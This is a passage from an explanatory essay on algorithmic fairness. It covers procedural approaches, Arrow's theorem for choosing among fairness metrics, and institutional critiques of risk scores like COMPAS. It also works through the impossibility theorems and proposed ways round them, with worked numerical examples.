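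Treating fairness as continuing work makes sense because populations and laws change, so a program that was acceptable last year may not be now. The comparison with cybersecurity is less convincing. Security staff mostly agree on what a break-in is, but an AI agent can't flag a disparity until someone specifies which differences to look for. If it monitors only selection rates, it will miss a gap in false positive rates. FAIR also leaves most of the choices to the organisation. Tian recommends seeking feedback from users and other affected people, but that gives them less power than the borrowers had in EARN.

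### What makes the procedure fair

The obvious objection to proceduralism is that the procedure has to be fair too. People who disagree about fairness may also disagree about who should take part, whether a majority is enough, and who writes the list of options. If they need a second procedure to settle that, they can ask whether it is fair, and so on without end.

Luo and colleagues made several such choices before the negotiation began. They invited only potential borrowers, required unanimity and offered eight metrics that experts had devised. The choice of metrics probably mattered, because some participants in their later study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), preferred to design their own.

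Rawls faced a version of this objection. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone, since nobody made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Rawls's behalf that the original position creates no new obligations but helps people work out what follows from convictions they already hold, such as that nobody's race should affect the principles they live under. This is a good reply to Dworkin, but it means the procedure is only as fair as the convictions behind it. Other critics deny that Rawls included the right convictions. Some think, for instance, that the parties should know their own aims in life.

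A better answer for proceduralists is that the regress can stop wherever people agree. Two people may both accept that nobody should judge their own case, one because the rule prevents mistakes and the other because it shows respect. This is an incompletely theorized agreement about a procedure, and they don't need a further procedure to justify it. Whether enough people share enough of these beliefs is an empirical question. More people would probably agree that defendants should be able to challenge a score than would agree on calibration. But that right is of limited use if nobody has decided what would make a score wrong.

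### Majorities and vetoes

A majority can also choose a standard that harms everyone else. Suppose only people without the outcome voted in the two-group example, since only they could be wrongly flagged. If each voted for their own group's advantage, B would win 800 to 500 and could keep its much lower false positive rate.

The members of EARN's first team agreed to drop minority preferences. One member's three favourites were consistency, predictive parity and an equal chance of approval for creditworthy people in each group. None of these was in the final agreement, but the member still consented to it.

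Rawls had a similar worry about John Locke's version of the social contract, in which people know their own sex, race and wealth when they agree on a constitution. Rawls thought they could rationally agree to a constitution that gave political rights only to men with property. The veil of ignorance prevents this by hiding the facts people would use to favour themselves, but real voters know these facts.

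Requiring unanimity protects minorities in a different way, since any group can refuse a standard that harms it. But it also lets a group that benefits from the current system block every change, as B could if it benefits from the existing score.

A third option is to forbid some results however people vote, as laws against discrimination do. This is probably the best protection, but it gives up part of the idea that agreeing on a procedure is enough. If people can reject a properly chosen standard because it is too unfair to a minority, they are judging it by something other than the procedure. They must therefore already agree on a little of what fairness requires, though perhaps only on what it rules out.

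### Arrow's theorem and rankings of metrics

Even well-meaning voters can have trouble combining their views. Suppose three people rank three metrics:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Equal error rates | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Ben | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equal error rates |
| Cara | Demographic parity | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |

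Two of the three prefer equal error rates to predictive parity, two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity, and two prefer demographic parity to equal error rates. So whichever metric they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each of a fixed, finite number of people, with ties allowed, and produce a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

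- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
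- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. If everyone's ranking of those two stays the same, the group's must too, even if people change their minds about *z*.

If there are more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a choice between two metrics, such as the ones ProPublica and Northpointe defended, and majority voting works there. The theorem also doesn't mean that every group of voters will end up in a cycle. In EARN, if we rank the metrics a person didn't list below those they did, conditional statistical parity beats each of the other seven in a head-to-head vote. For example, it beats counterfactual fairness by 11 to 6, with one person listing neither.

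Arrow's conditions can also hold together when preferences have a suitable pattern. Suppose people are choosing how large a gap between groups to allow, and each person likes a gap less the further it is from their favourite size in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The 18 people in EARN chose limits for group metrics from 0% to 30%, and the middle two were 8% and 10%. If their preferences had this pattern and a nineteenth person joined them, the winning limit would be between 8% and 10%, whatever limit that person preferred. So people may find it easier to agree on how much unfairness to tolerate than on how to measure it. There is some evidence that discussion can move people's preferences towards this pattern.

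A group can also give up one of the conditions. Under the Borda count, which WeBuildAI used, each alternative gets more points the higher a person ranks it. This violates independence and lets people help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last. Alternatively, people can grade each metric, for example as "good" or "poor", and the group can rank the metrics by their median grades. With an odd number of people, at least three, this satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good".

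A related problem arises when one person ranks programs by several metrics, which then take the place of voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria used this way because a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. The rule for combining the rankings therefore does not have to handle every possible combination.

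Metrics also provide numbers as well as rankings. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses a different theorem, by Harsanyi, to argue that someone who cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy should combine them in a weighted sum:

*V* = *w*₁*u*₁(*m*₁) + *w*₂*u*₂(*m*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*m*ₙ)

Here *m*₁ is the program's result on the first measure, *u*₁ converts that result into how much the person values it, and *w*₁ is the weight they give that measure. Suppose two programs are equally accurate. The first has a 15-point gap in false positive rates but satisfies predictive parity. The second has equal false positive rates, but the share of flags that are correct differs by 17 points between groups. If each point of either gap is equally bad, the first program is slightly better. If a point of the false positive gap is twice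 as bad, the second is clearly better. Kinney accepts that the weights can't be derived from mathematics and that people have to argue for them on moral grounds.

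## The view that algorithms do not need a definition of fairness

Narayanan thinks fairness belongs to the whole institution that uses an algorithm, so nobody can find it by studying the algorithm alone. An algorithm only produces scores, and what happens to people depends on the court, company or welfare office that uses them. On this view, people who negotiate over fairness metrics, or combine them in a weighted sum, make a category error by assuming that an algorithm itself can be fair.

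He reached this view while working in the field. He co-wrote a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the five years it took as an exercise in disillusionment. He still thinks unequal error rates are worth knowing about, but only as a warning that the institution may be discriminating.

### What a comparison between groups leaves out

Narayanan doesn't say whether it would have been just to use the COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in them, but he lists reasons for doubt. A judge who jails someone because of a high score is acting on a crime that hasn't happened, and some legal theorists think a state that does this no longer respects people as responsible for their own choices. Defendants may be unable to understand or dispute their scores. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood also harms others who live there. These problems could all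 arise with a score that was calibrated and had equal error rates.

The test shows that removing a disparity might not make COMPAS just, but the disparity may still have been harmful. Someone can believe both that jailing people on a prediction is wrong and that it is worse if the mistakes fall mainly on Black defendants.

A more basic problem with hiring software is that much of it may not work. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. Some products test how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tried a video tool called Retorio found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that does not work could still look fair, since one that picked applicants at random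 would, on average, satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates.

Narayanan thinks even an unbiased tool of this kind wrongs applicants, because having to perform for a machine is demeaning. The people who have to do so are mostly retail and call-centre workers, and rarely the engineers who build the tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less strict view, argued by Creel and Hellman, that an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one if every lender uses the same tool and the same person can't borrow anywhere. On either view, a metric computed for one program would miss the problem.

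Narayanan suspects that many employers don't know how to choose good staff, and that the software lets them avoid admitting it. Correcting its bias is then "a bandage for a bandage". Powles and Nissenbaum made a similar complaint in a 2018 essay whose title calls "solving" bias in AI a "seductive diversion". As Raghavan explains their argument, technical work on fairness can draw attention away from larger ethical questions, and making an unethical practice slightly fairer does not make it ethical. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) similarly criticize computer scientists' habit of abstracting a program from the people and institutions around it.

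Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, apply this criticism to the theorems showing that several metrics conflict. They describe the common practice of calling this result the impossibility of fairness as "mistaking the map for the territory", because the theorems concern only three statistical measures. They also worry that the word "impossible" encourages people to give up and treat every system as equally legitimate. In their view, there may still be right answers, even though the theorems show that there are no easy ones.

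They also explain how a score can change an institution without anyone deciding to change it. A judge passing sentence is supposed to consider deterrence, rehabilitation, just punishment, and preventing further crimes by the offender. Only the last of these is scored, so judges who see the score may start to give that aim more weight, which would change sentencing policy without any debate in a legislature.

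In other cases, people have no way to correct a mistake. In the Netherlands, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud caused a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan says that such systems often rely on flawed data and give the people they accuse no chance to appeal. A family in that position needs someone to check its records, which can be done without a theory of fairness. The family would be no better off if the system made just as many mistakes about other groups.

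### How to design an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning organisations in which people and software make decisions together. He uses "bureaucracy" as a neutral term that includes private companies. Many technologists have a picture of bureaucracy that Narayanan thinks is almost entirely wrong. They imagine that a bureaucracy first sets its goals, then finds the policy that best achieves them, and then has its staff carry it out. If they were right, software could take over everything after the first step.

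Officials seldom agree on goals before choosing a policy. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that they compare a few specific policies and discover what they value from the one they prefer. Someone who can't say how much freedom they would give up for safety may still be able to choose between two bail policies. But software needs explicit goals, and if officials can't supply them, programmers may choose whatever is convenient. For example, when hospitals began using algorithms to allocate organs, the algorithms prioritised getting the most benefit from each organ over other considerations, such as which patients are more deserving. Narayanan says this was a massive change in medical ethics, made with little public debate. He suggests that people set goals while a model is being built, so that they can see which policies each choice would produce.

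He also wants researchers to measure harms and benefits they usually ignore. Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. Suppose people think a month in jail is half as bad as being robbed. Jailing someone for a month to prevent one robbery would then do more good than harm only if that person had more than a 50% chance of committing it. In ProPublica's data, only 20% of the people labelled medium or high risk for violent crime were arrested for one within two years. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

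This is a powerful argument against pretrial detention, and it involves no comparison between racial groups. But it assumes that a defendant's suffering counts as much as a victim's, which some people would consider unfair to victims.

An organization could also spend less on prediction. Suppose the charity in the two-group example pays $20 to score each of the 2,000 people and $50 for each offer of debt advice. With 560 offers, it spends $68,000 in total and reaches 420 of the 700 people who will default. If it spent the same money on offers to people chosen at random, without scoring anyone, it could make 1,360 offers and expect to reach 476 of the people who will default. If scoring cost only $5 a person, the software would be the better choice, since random offers for the same money would reach only about 266. A charity that discussed only which metric its software should satisfy would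 never consider doing without scoring.

Finally, Narayanan thinks designers should pay more attention to the staff who deal with the public. Judges sometimes override a risk score for good moral reasons, such as a young defendant's lesser responsibility. But in one study, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. He imagines a future program that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such a program was not close, but AI has improved a lot since then, so this may be out of date.

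### Reform before and after the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) asks what would happen if a risk score were perfect. In the two-group example, it would flag the 500 people in A and the 200 in B who have the outcome, and nobody else. It would make no mistakes, so it would satisfy equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration. If everyone flagged were jailed, half of A and a fifth of B would go to jail. Green attributes the higher rate of reoffending among Black Americans to past and present discrimination. A perfect score would therefore punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination had created.

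Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it covers only the moment of decision. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also covers what happens before and after. Better access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime, and could narrow the gap in base rates. Courts can also make a high score less harmful. Several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can sometimes help with such reforms, and several US states already use them to clear old criminal records faster.

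"Escape" is too strong a word for Green's proposal, because the mathematics still applies. Raghavan notes that a program predicting who needs support will also violate some fairness metric when base rates differ, although people may mind less if nobody goes to jail. Closing the gap in base rates could also take decades, and judges have to decide what to do with defendants in the meantime. But Green is right that choosing a metric isn't the only option, since a county that can't agree on how to distribute mistaken detentions between groups can still agree to detain fewer people.

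### Metrics as warning signs

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism but think measurement can still help reformers by revealing problems, even if it can't solve them. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that several commercial facial analysis systems worked significantly worse for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their systems. Raghavan, one of Abebe's co-authors, adds that metrics might detect gross unfairness even though they can't certify that an algorithm is fair.

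The case also casts doubt on the idea that measuring bias is a diversion. According to Abebe and colleagues, the research and campaigning that followed led governments to question, limit or ban facial recognition in some settings. A comparison between groups had helped start the larger debate. Narayanan himself says it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent deeper reform.

Warning signs have problems too. Once people know that an organisation will be judged by a number, they may improve the number and neglect what it was meant to reveal. Abebe and colleagues say this has happened with a US guideline for spotting discriminatory hiring. Raghavan points out that when base rates differ, every imperfect algorithm will fail at least one plausible test. No standard set of tests can therefore serve as a minimum for all uses, and someone has to decide which failures matter in each setting.

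That decision was easy for facial analysis because few people would defend software that works worst for people with darker skin, and making it more accurate for them doesn't require making it less accurate for anyone else. The decision is harder for COMPAS, where closing the gap in false positive rates would open a gap on another metric. A court would need some view of what fairness requires before deciding whether to act on the warning.

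Comparisons are also still needed when a tool works. Suppose a hiring test predicts job performance well and applicants can appeal, but the employer requires women to score higher than men. Women would have a serious complaint, and the employer couldn't answer it by proving that the test was accurate.

### Whether the definition has only moved

Looking at the whole institution raises the same disagreements. Narayanan cites Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within each county, releases increased by similar amounts for both races. A Black defendant in a city could object that the state had given white defendants a larger benefit, and the state could reply that it had treated Black and white defendants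 in the same county alike. Both would be looking at the whole institution and would agree about the facts, but they would disagree about who should be compared with whom.

Giving staff more discretion also makes comparisons necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Albright's finding that judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. This supports Narayanan, because nobody could have discovered the disparity by reading the algorithm. But Albright had to compare racial groups to discover it, and anyone who objects to it relies on some idea of equal treatment.

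Green acknowledges that he needs such ideas. The first step in his method is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, he thinks ordinary fairness metrics may be enough. But he admits that people disagree about the answers, and that supporters of those metrics tend to answer no even for bail. He also calls social justice "essentially contested", citing Gallie. A reformer who follows his method still has to defend a view of justice, though not a mathematical formula for it.

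So this view mostly replaces the question of what makes an algorithm fair with the question of what makes an institution fair. That is still progress, because people can often tell that one institution is better than another without a complete definition of fairness. Nearly everyone would prefer a welfare office that checks its data and hears appeals to one that does neither, whatever they think of calibration. They may also agree to scrap a hiring tool that doesn't work. They will find it harder to agree when a reform helps one group but harms another, or costs a company money.

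Narayanan gives an example from 2016, when Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. He considers this unjust because it perpetuates existing inequalities, but he doesn't think a scholar's definition of fairness can settle how much Amazon should do about it. He thinks that is a question for democratic politics. He also notes that redistribution is unpopular with the American public, so voters might well leave the delivery areas unchanged. If he still thought the choice of areas unjust after that, he would be relying on an idea of fairness that did not come from the vote.

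## Does mathematics rule out agreement?

All five views have to account for proofs, the best known from 2016, that several popular fairness metrics can't all be satisfied at once. The basic proofs are short enough to check by hand, and they rule out much less than some people think. They don't show that fairness is impossible or that nobody could agree on what it is.

### Why equally reliable flags come with unequal errors

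Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the metrics in the COMPAS dispute by an equation that follows from counting. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The system misses a share of these people, the false negative rate (FNR), so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. Let PPV, or positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are correct. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. If 75% of flags are correct, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

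FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the two-group example, this gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% for A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5% for B, which matches the counts. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

Suppose again that the designer wants to lower A's false positive rate to 5%. Something else in the equation has to change:

| | A now | A, same share of flags correct | A, same share missed | B |
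|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 300 | 75 | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% | 92% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first repair keeps predictive parity, but the system misses 425 of the 500 people in A who have the outcome. The second loses predictive parity and would need much better information about A.

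The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high label. If the labels had been equally reliable for both races and had missed the same share of rearrested defendants in each, the ratio would still have been 1.6 because of the difference in base rates. The rest of the gap arose mainly because the software missed a smaller share of rearrested defendants who were Black. Predictive parity therefore made some imbalance in the errors inevitable, but not the particular imbalance that COMPAS produced.

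A system that never flags anyone wrongly can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates, even when base rates differ. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it meets both criteria if it misses the same share of people with the outcome in each group, such as 40%.

### The theorem about risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole by considering every score and not only the flags. They asked when a risk score can meet three conditions:

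- It is calibrated within groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied three fairness conditions for scores that estimate how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as reoffending. The first is calibration, which requires that among people in each group given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. The second requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and the third requires the same for people who don't. The last two are versions of equal error rates for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in each.

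The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. If ten people each have a score of 30%, their scores add up to three, and three of them should have the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. By the last two conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. So in each group:

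(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

This simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1 for group A and 4*x* + *y* = 1 for group B. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 3*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the outcome must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and this result doesn't follow. The designer can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score may still fail, as Hedden's coin predictor did. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that, if people with the same data must get the same score, deciding whether any informative score would meet the conditions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.

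Near-equality doesn't help much in the two-group example. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated and people accept differences of five percentage points between the groups' average scores. By the same algebra, people in A who have the outcome would still need an average score of about 92%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version. If all three conditions hold to within a proportion *ε*, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(*ε*), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) in each group, where

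*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, *f* is about 0.105. For 5%, it is about 0.32, which is more than the gap in base rates between A and B. The general version therefore puts no limit on that example, even though the direct calculation does.

The proof applies to human judgment as well as to algorithms. A judge who forms a view of each defendant's risk is in effect assigning scores. If the judge only says yes or no, "release" and "detain" can be treated as two scores, each equal to the share of defendants given that decision who would reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any method of estimating people's risk of being a carrier will either skew the estimates for one sex, give non-carriers of one sex higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher estimates on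 average than carriers of the other. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict*, Raghavan therefore locates the problem in "the very act of predicting risk". A county that replaced COMPAS with its judges' intuition would still have the conflict, though it would be harder to measure.

### Adding up the unfairness

The 2016 theorem leaves open how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for this. They assume only that a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so that 30% of all the people who score 30% have the outcome, even if the share differs between groups. Then:

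imbalance among people without the outcome + imbalance among people with it + miscalibration = mean squared error × gap in group membership

Each imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score, summed over all scores. Elzayn and Goldin weight each difference by the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the fraction of those people in group A.

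On the right-hand side, the mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The gap in group membership is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the two-group example, this is 71% − 38%, or 33 percentage points.

The flags in that example can serve as a score, since 75% of all flagged people have the outcome and 19% of unflagged people do. The table compares them with a cruder score that gives everyone in A 50% and everyone in B 20%:

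| | Flags | Group base rates as scores |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among people without the outcome | 0.0128 | 0.0462 |
| Imbalance among people with the outcome | 0 | 0.0214 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0417 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0545 | 0.0676 |
| Mean squared error | 0.165 | 0.205 |

About three-quarters of the total for the flags comes from the gap in outcome rates among people who were not flagged. Someone who checked only error rates and predictive parity would miss this. The cruder score is perfectly calibrated, but its total is higher because it is less accurate.

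The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly. If all three kinds of unfairness are zero, the right-hand side must be zero, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal. The equation also means that a designer who fixes one metric by making the score less accurate adds more unfairness elsewhere than they remove. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, giving them more information lowered total unfairness. Methods designed to improve fairness tended to reduce one kind of unfairness, increase another and raise the total.

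But a lower total isn't necessarily fairer. The terms can be negative, so a score that is too harsh on one group in one respect and too lenient in another could have a total near zero. The weights also come from arithmetic rather than ethics, so a program could treat a very small group terribly and hardly change the total. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their equation describes what is possible and can't determine which kind of unfairness is worse.

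### Why a longer checklist may not help

One response to these conflicts is to test a system on many metrics and accept it if it passes them all. Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist can certify fairness as they define it.

Most of their criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose everyone in one group earns $30,000, while in the other group half earn $20,000 and half earn $40,000. The average incomes are the same, but the shares of people earning less than $25,000 are different. Two other groups could match on both measures and still differ in another way.

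To prove this in general, Smola and Smola represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it if the arrow doesn't extend in that direction. A list of *m* criteria covers at most *m* dimensions. If the groups' data differ, the arrow has some length, so if the groups satisfy every criterion on the list, the arrow must point in a direction the list doesn't cover. The groups would fail a new criterion in that direction. Unlike the 2016 theorem, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

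They also proved approximate versions:

- **The best possible list.** Rank the independent directions in which people's data vary, with variances *λ*₁ ≥ *λ*₂ ≥ …, and check the first *m*. The largest difference that can remain is *Rλ*ₘ₊₁^*r*, where *R* and *r* limit how much of the difference can lie in directions of little variation. If the variances shrink like 1/*j*² and *r* is 1/2, doubling the length of the list roughly halves the largest remaining difference.
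- **Criteria with a tolerance.** If the groups may differ by up to *ε* on each of *m* independent criteria, some other criterion will still fail whenever the total difference exceeds √*m* × *ε*. For 16 criteria and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 0.2.
- **Calibrated scores.** If a calibrated score satisfies the best *m* criteria for equal error rates, its average error in each group is at most 1/(√(*m* + 1) × |*p*_A − *p*_B|). For base rates of 50% and 20%, this places no limit on the error until there are 11 criteria, and with 99 criteria the limit is still a third. The 2016 theorem is much stronger here, because it needs only the two average scores to be equal.

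This theorem uses a very demanding standard of "fairness", since a checklist certifies it only if passing guarantees that the two groups' data are identical. Few people think fairness requires men and women to have the same distribution of heights, and the criterion that fails may be one that nobody cares about. If people agreed that fairness consisted of three particular metrics, a system that passed all three would be fair by their definition, and the theorem would give them no reason to change it. Smola and Smola accept that a finite list can cover a limited family of criteria. In their test on COMPAS data, the difference left after only two well-chosen criteria was too small to measure.

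Their results about pairs of metrics matter more for the disputes in this field. When base rates differ, each pair of the three main requirements conflicts:

| Requirements | What follows |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal error rates at every threshold | The score carries no information about the outcome |
| Equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same in both groups | The score separates people with and without the outcome perfectly |
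| Demographic parity at every threshold, and scores that mean the same in both groups | No such score exists |

The last row is easy to check for calibrated scores. The average score in each group must equal that group's base rate, 50% in A and 20% in B, but demographic parity at every threshold would give both groups the same average score.

The first row is bad news for engineers who try to remove group information from data, in the hope that any program trained on what is left will be fair. If the cleaned data satisfy both requirements, they are useless for prediction. Partial cleaning can work, but only up to a limit. For yes-or-no decisions, in each group:

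(1 − FNR) − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / |*p*_A − *p*_B|

The left-hand side measures how well the decisions distinguish people with the outcome from people without it. Suppose a system flags 60% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it in both groups. It then flags 40% of A and 28% of B. The 12-point gap divided by the 30-point difference in base rates is 0.4, which equals the difference between 60% and 20%, so this system distinguishes people as well as its gaps allow.

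*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) describes a limit that arises even with a single fairness metric, when one group's outcomes are harder to predict than another's. If the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of one group, a rule that is equally accurate for both groups must be wrong about at least 20% of the other.

### Ways round the theorems

Each theorem rests on assumptions, and researchers have tried dropping them one at a time.

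The simplest to drop is exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, used five datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh, and a US census survey. They drew 16 prediction tasks from these and paired them with traits such as sex and race, which gave 32 combinations. For each combination, they looked for a list of people to flag that was 70% correct and had nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and shares of correct flags across groups. They found at least one such list in 29 of the 32. Some of the results were:

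| Task | Groups | Base rates | Length of list that works (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, US | Women, men | 44%, 49% | Any |
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | Any |
| Maths exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, US | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |

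Bell and colleagues conclude that a margin of five percentage points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20. But they built the lists using the true outcomes, which nobody knows when a real program has to choose people. They leave open how to find a model that could produce such lists without that information.

A small difference can also be a large ratio. In the two-group example, suppose the system flags only 100 people in A and 40 in B, and 75% of the flags in each group are correct. It misses 85% of the people with the outcome in each group, and its false positive rates are 5% in A and 1.25% in B. The groups are now within five percentage points of each other on all three metrics, but people without the outcome are still four times as likely to be flagged in A. Than compares groups by ratios partly for this reason.

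Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, dropped the assumption that a single output must meet every requirement. They ask for calibration from the scores, and for equal error rates only from the decisions that follow when someone applies a single cut-off to everyone. In the two-group example, a designer could raise B's false positive rate to 20% by removing the flags from 11% of flagged people in B at random and flagging 16% of the others. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The designer could give each person a score equal to the share of people with the outcome among those in their group with the same flag:

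| | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 33% |
| Group B | 43% | 11% |

These scores are calibrated. If a decision-maker acts on every score of at least 40%, the decisions have equal error rates.

This reconciles two requirements that many people thought incompatible, but the designer had to make the program worse for B on purpose, and only 43% of B's flags are correct, compared with 75% of A's. The method also depends on the cut-off. Someone who thinks both kinds of error equally bad would set it at 50%, and these scores would then no longer meet both requirements.

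Reich and Vijaykumar look for the most accurate scores that meet both requirements. Such scores may need less deliberate error than this example. They prove that more informative data make such scores easier to find. On COMPAS data, they removed the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending example, their method gave the lender more profit and creditworthy people a better chance of a loan than leaving out sensitive data did. But Raghavan points out that a judge might not apply a fixed cut-off.

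Another option is to let the program refer some cases to a person. Raghavan explains that if the remaining cases have the same base rate in each group, the theorem no longer prevents the program from meeting all three conditions on them. In the two-group example, the program could refer everyone it flags in A. The base rate among the other 600 people in A would fall from 50% to 33%, which is still above B's 20%, so it would have to refer more people from A. The theorem would still apply to the court as a whole, program and judge together, because the judge also has to estimate risk in the difficult cases.

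In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, knowing that an agency will judge them from imperfect evidence. The agency makes a favourable decision about a share *T* of people who comply and a smaller share *F* of people who don't. If a favourable decision is worth *r* to someone, they comply when complying costs them no more than *r*(*T* − *F*).

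The agency first equalises *T* and *F* across groups by adding random errors. It then changes *r* for each group until the same share of each group complies. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity also holds. Penn and Patty proved that some combination of rewards always achieves this without discouraging compliance.

In the first example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without an incentive, and a larger reward for the second group raises its share to 50%. In another, the same reward for both groups brings both to 84%. In a third, equal treatment works only if the agency punishes compliance, which lowers the compliance rate from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

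So the agency can often equalise the statistics only by giving the same decision different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, but many people who accept those would object to fines that depended on race. Their model also doesn't apply to past behaviour, such as crimes a defendant has already committed.

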